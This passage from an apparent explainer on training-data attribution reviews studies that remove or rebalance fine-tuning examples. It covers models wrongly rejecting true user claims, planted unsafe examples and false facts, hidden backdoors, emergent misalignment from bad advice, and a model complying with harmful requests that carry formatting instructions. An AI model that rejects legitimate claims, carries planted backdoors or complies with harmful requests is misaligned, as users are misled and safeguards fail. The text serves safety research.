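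Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these rejections and of added examples that correctly answer questions about real inventions. The models rejected true claims less often when trained on fewer of the rejections or more of the correct answers.

They also repeated the test with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Models trained without it rejected fewer true claims overall, so the 250 examples weren't the only source of the problem. All of these models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the improvement didn't come from a general tendency to agree with the user.

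This is much stronger evidence than a TURF count, because the researchers changed a describable slice of the training data and the failure changed with it. Deleting 250 random examples from 940,000 would almost certainly do nothing, so it would be too weak a control. Deleting 250 other CoCoNot examples would show whether the wording of the invention questions matters or any rejections would have the same effect.

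Murray and colleagues suggest that the datasets interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Lower rejection rates without CoCoNot don't prove this, because two separate effects could simply add up. These invented rates of rejecting true claims show the difference:

| Training data | Effects that add up | Effects that interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part of CoCoNot | 5% | 5% |
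| Only the 250 invention examples | 25% | 25% |
| Only the rest of CoCoNot | 15% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 60% |

In the middle column, the 250 examples add 20 points to the error whether or not the rest of CoCoNot is present. In the last column, they add 20 points alone but 45 alongside the rest, so, as with crowdworkers and labelling rules, the separate effects can't be summed. To establish an interaction, the researchers would need to show that the 250 examples raise the error more when the rest of CoCoNot is present.

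### Removing examples or balancing them

With 250 rejections and no correct answers to similar questions, the form of the question perfectly predicts the response, so the model can learn to reject these questions by their form alone, whether or not the claim is true. Adding 250 correctly answered questions about real inventions would break that link, because only half the questions in that form would then be paired with a rejection. Deleting the rejections would also remove the link, but the model may still learn from the rest of CoCoNot to contradict people.

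Deletion seems to do little harm here, since the models kept rejecting false claims about inventions. Dropping all 11,000 examples is riskier because CoCoNot also covers other reasons not to comply, and Murray and colleagues don't report how those behaviours changed. Balancing preserves what the original examples teach, but someone has to write the new examples and know where the boundary should be. Adding good data can also be risky. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can turn a bad slice with little effect on its own into a hidden backdoor.

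A developer can also edit the examples. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the responses to such problems contain the phrase. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of the original examples and copies without the phrase. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, and how often the other models used it depended on the mixture.

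The phrase is harmless, but the experiment is well controlled. Deleting the phrase leaves the mathematics in place, so training on less mathematics can't explain the result. Rewriting the formal coding queries in plain language and retraining the model could test the "elucidate" case in the same way.

### Later training stages

These two retraining experiments are the only ones in the paper, and both stop after supervised fine-tuning. The finished Tülu 3 also went through preference training, where it learned from pairs of better and worse replies, and then reinforcement learning, where it was rewarded for answers that a program can check. Nobody has repeated the full process without the 250 invention examples, so their effect on the finished model is uncertain.

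Murray and colleagues compared the published versions of Tülu 3 from each training stage, tracking three other behaviors, including giving very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. The later stages strengthened some behaviors and weakened others, but didn't eliminate any. They found no simple way to predict these changes. The behaviors also appeared in larger versions of Tülu 3, with up to 405 billion parameters.

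Later training stages can also introduce failures. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reports in *Predictive data debugging* (2026) that training on Tülu 3's preference pairs improved general performance but weakened resistance to certain harmful requests. TURF wouldn't find the source of such a failure if it searched only the supervised examples.

### Removing unsafe examples

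In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested removing unsafe training examples that they had planted themselves. They mixed 66 to 97 of these examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned three language models on the result. They then used several methods to rank the training examples by how likely they were to be unsafe, deleted the top 30 from each ranking, and retrained.

The table shows their results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The detection score averages how well each method ranked unsafe examples above harmless ones, and a perfect score is 1. The other columns give the percentage of replies with the worst safety rating, for three sources of unsafe examples.

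| Training data | Detection score | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Without 30 chosen by similar representations | 0.989 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Without 30 chosen by WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Without 30 chosen by LESS, which compares gradients | 0.627 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Without any of the unsafe examples | – | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

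LESS was the worst of the three at finding unsafe examples, but removing the examples it selected gave the safest model in every column. LESS also beat WildGuard on both smaller models. The examples that look most unsafe may therefore not be the ones that affect the model most, which is a reason for caution about any method based on resemblance, including TURF.

The differences may be partly noise. On ToxicChat, the model trained without the 30 examples LESS chose was safer than the model trained without any unsafe examples, even though its training data still contained most of the unsafe examples. Each figure averages five sets of replies, apparently from one trained model, so it doesn't capture variation between training runs. Judging by the percentages, the researchers also seem to have tested safety on the same 10 to 30 prompts they had used to find the unsafe examples.

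Resemblance caused another problem when Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of harmful requests to the training data. The detection score for representation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585, and the score for LESS fell to 0.372. WildGuard's score hardly changed. Deleting the examples that the first two methods flag could therefore remove some of the data that teaches a model to refuse.

They also planted false facts, such as swapping Italy for Canada, and tested questions on which the fine-tuned model always gave the planted answer. They then deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. The retrained model gave the planted answer 1% of the time when the examples were ranked by the best method, a simple comparison of gradients, and 27% of the time when they were ranked by a search for shared words. This gap is good evidence that the choice of examples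 mattered. The total drop from 100% is harder to interpret, because some answers might have changed even if the model had been retrained without deleting anything.

### Differences within a set of bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad example makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order for each condition.

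Random removal hardly changed the rate. Removing the fifth of examples with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. "Bad career advice" is therefore a coherent slice, but its examples differ a good deal in their effects, much like the images of men in glasses in CelebA. Even the least influential examples produced a misaligned model when the researchers trained on them alone.

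They repeated the experiment with equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard could tell the two apart almost perfectly, but removing the examples it rated most harmful worked no better than removing those with the highest influence scores. If half the data is bad advice and a developer deletes only a fifth of the data, even a perfect classifier leaves most of the bad advice in place, so it matters which bad examples the developer deletes.

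Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that removal worked on four other mixed datasets, including insecure code and mistaken mathematics. They measured influence on an internal direction that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than the usual influence on particular test answers, because they argued that attribution from single answers tends to favour training examples with similar wording.

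### Removing data from four source models

The failures in these experiments came from data the researchers had chosen because it was bad. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead examines a failure that arose in ordinary preference training. After this training, Ai2's OLMo 2 7B complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

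To find the cause, the researchers measured how the model's internal activations differed between a harmful reply and the earlier refusal. They compared this difference with the one between the preferred and rejected replies in each of 378,000 training pairs. They treated pairs in which the two differences pointed in the same direction as possible causes, and in many of these pairs the preferred reply was the harmful one.

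| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Swapping did better than deletion, as expected if many labels were wrong, but slightly lowered performance on a math test. Removing whole source models did best. D3M found the opposite pattern, with deleting named slices of faces doing worse than deleting chosen images. The amount of data may explain part of this difference. If the 20 models had contributed equally, four of them would account for about 75,000 pairs, well over twice the 30,000.

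### Behaviours that survived removal

Removing training examples often failed to change broader habits in Rosser and Lee's 2026 study, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible, then retrained the model. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing random examples.

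Their methods did work when they knew where the bad data was. In a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, they removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Random | 13.9% |
| Chosen by an approximate influence function | 12.2% |
| Chosen by a language model that read each example | 0.0% |

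The influence scores did much worse here than in the bad-advice experiment, perhaps partly because Rosser and Lee removed half of the data. Removing that much lets an accurate judge eliminate nearly all the bad advice, so ranking the bad examples by their effect adds little.

The broader habits may come from outside the fine-tuning data. All seven behaviours except refusal increased even when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems. Removing every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the share of replies with bold formatting. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant replies brings them out.

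OLMo 3's earlier training included Tülu 3 data, so the retrained models had been trained on similar replies before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee retested two of the behaviours starting from a version without that earlier stage, and removing data worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.
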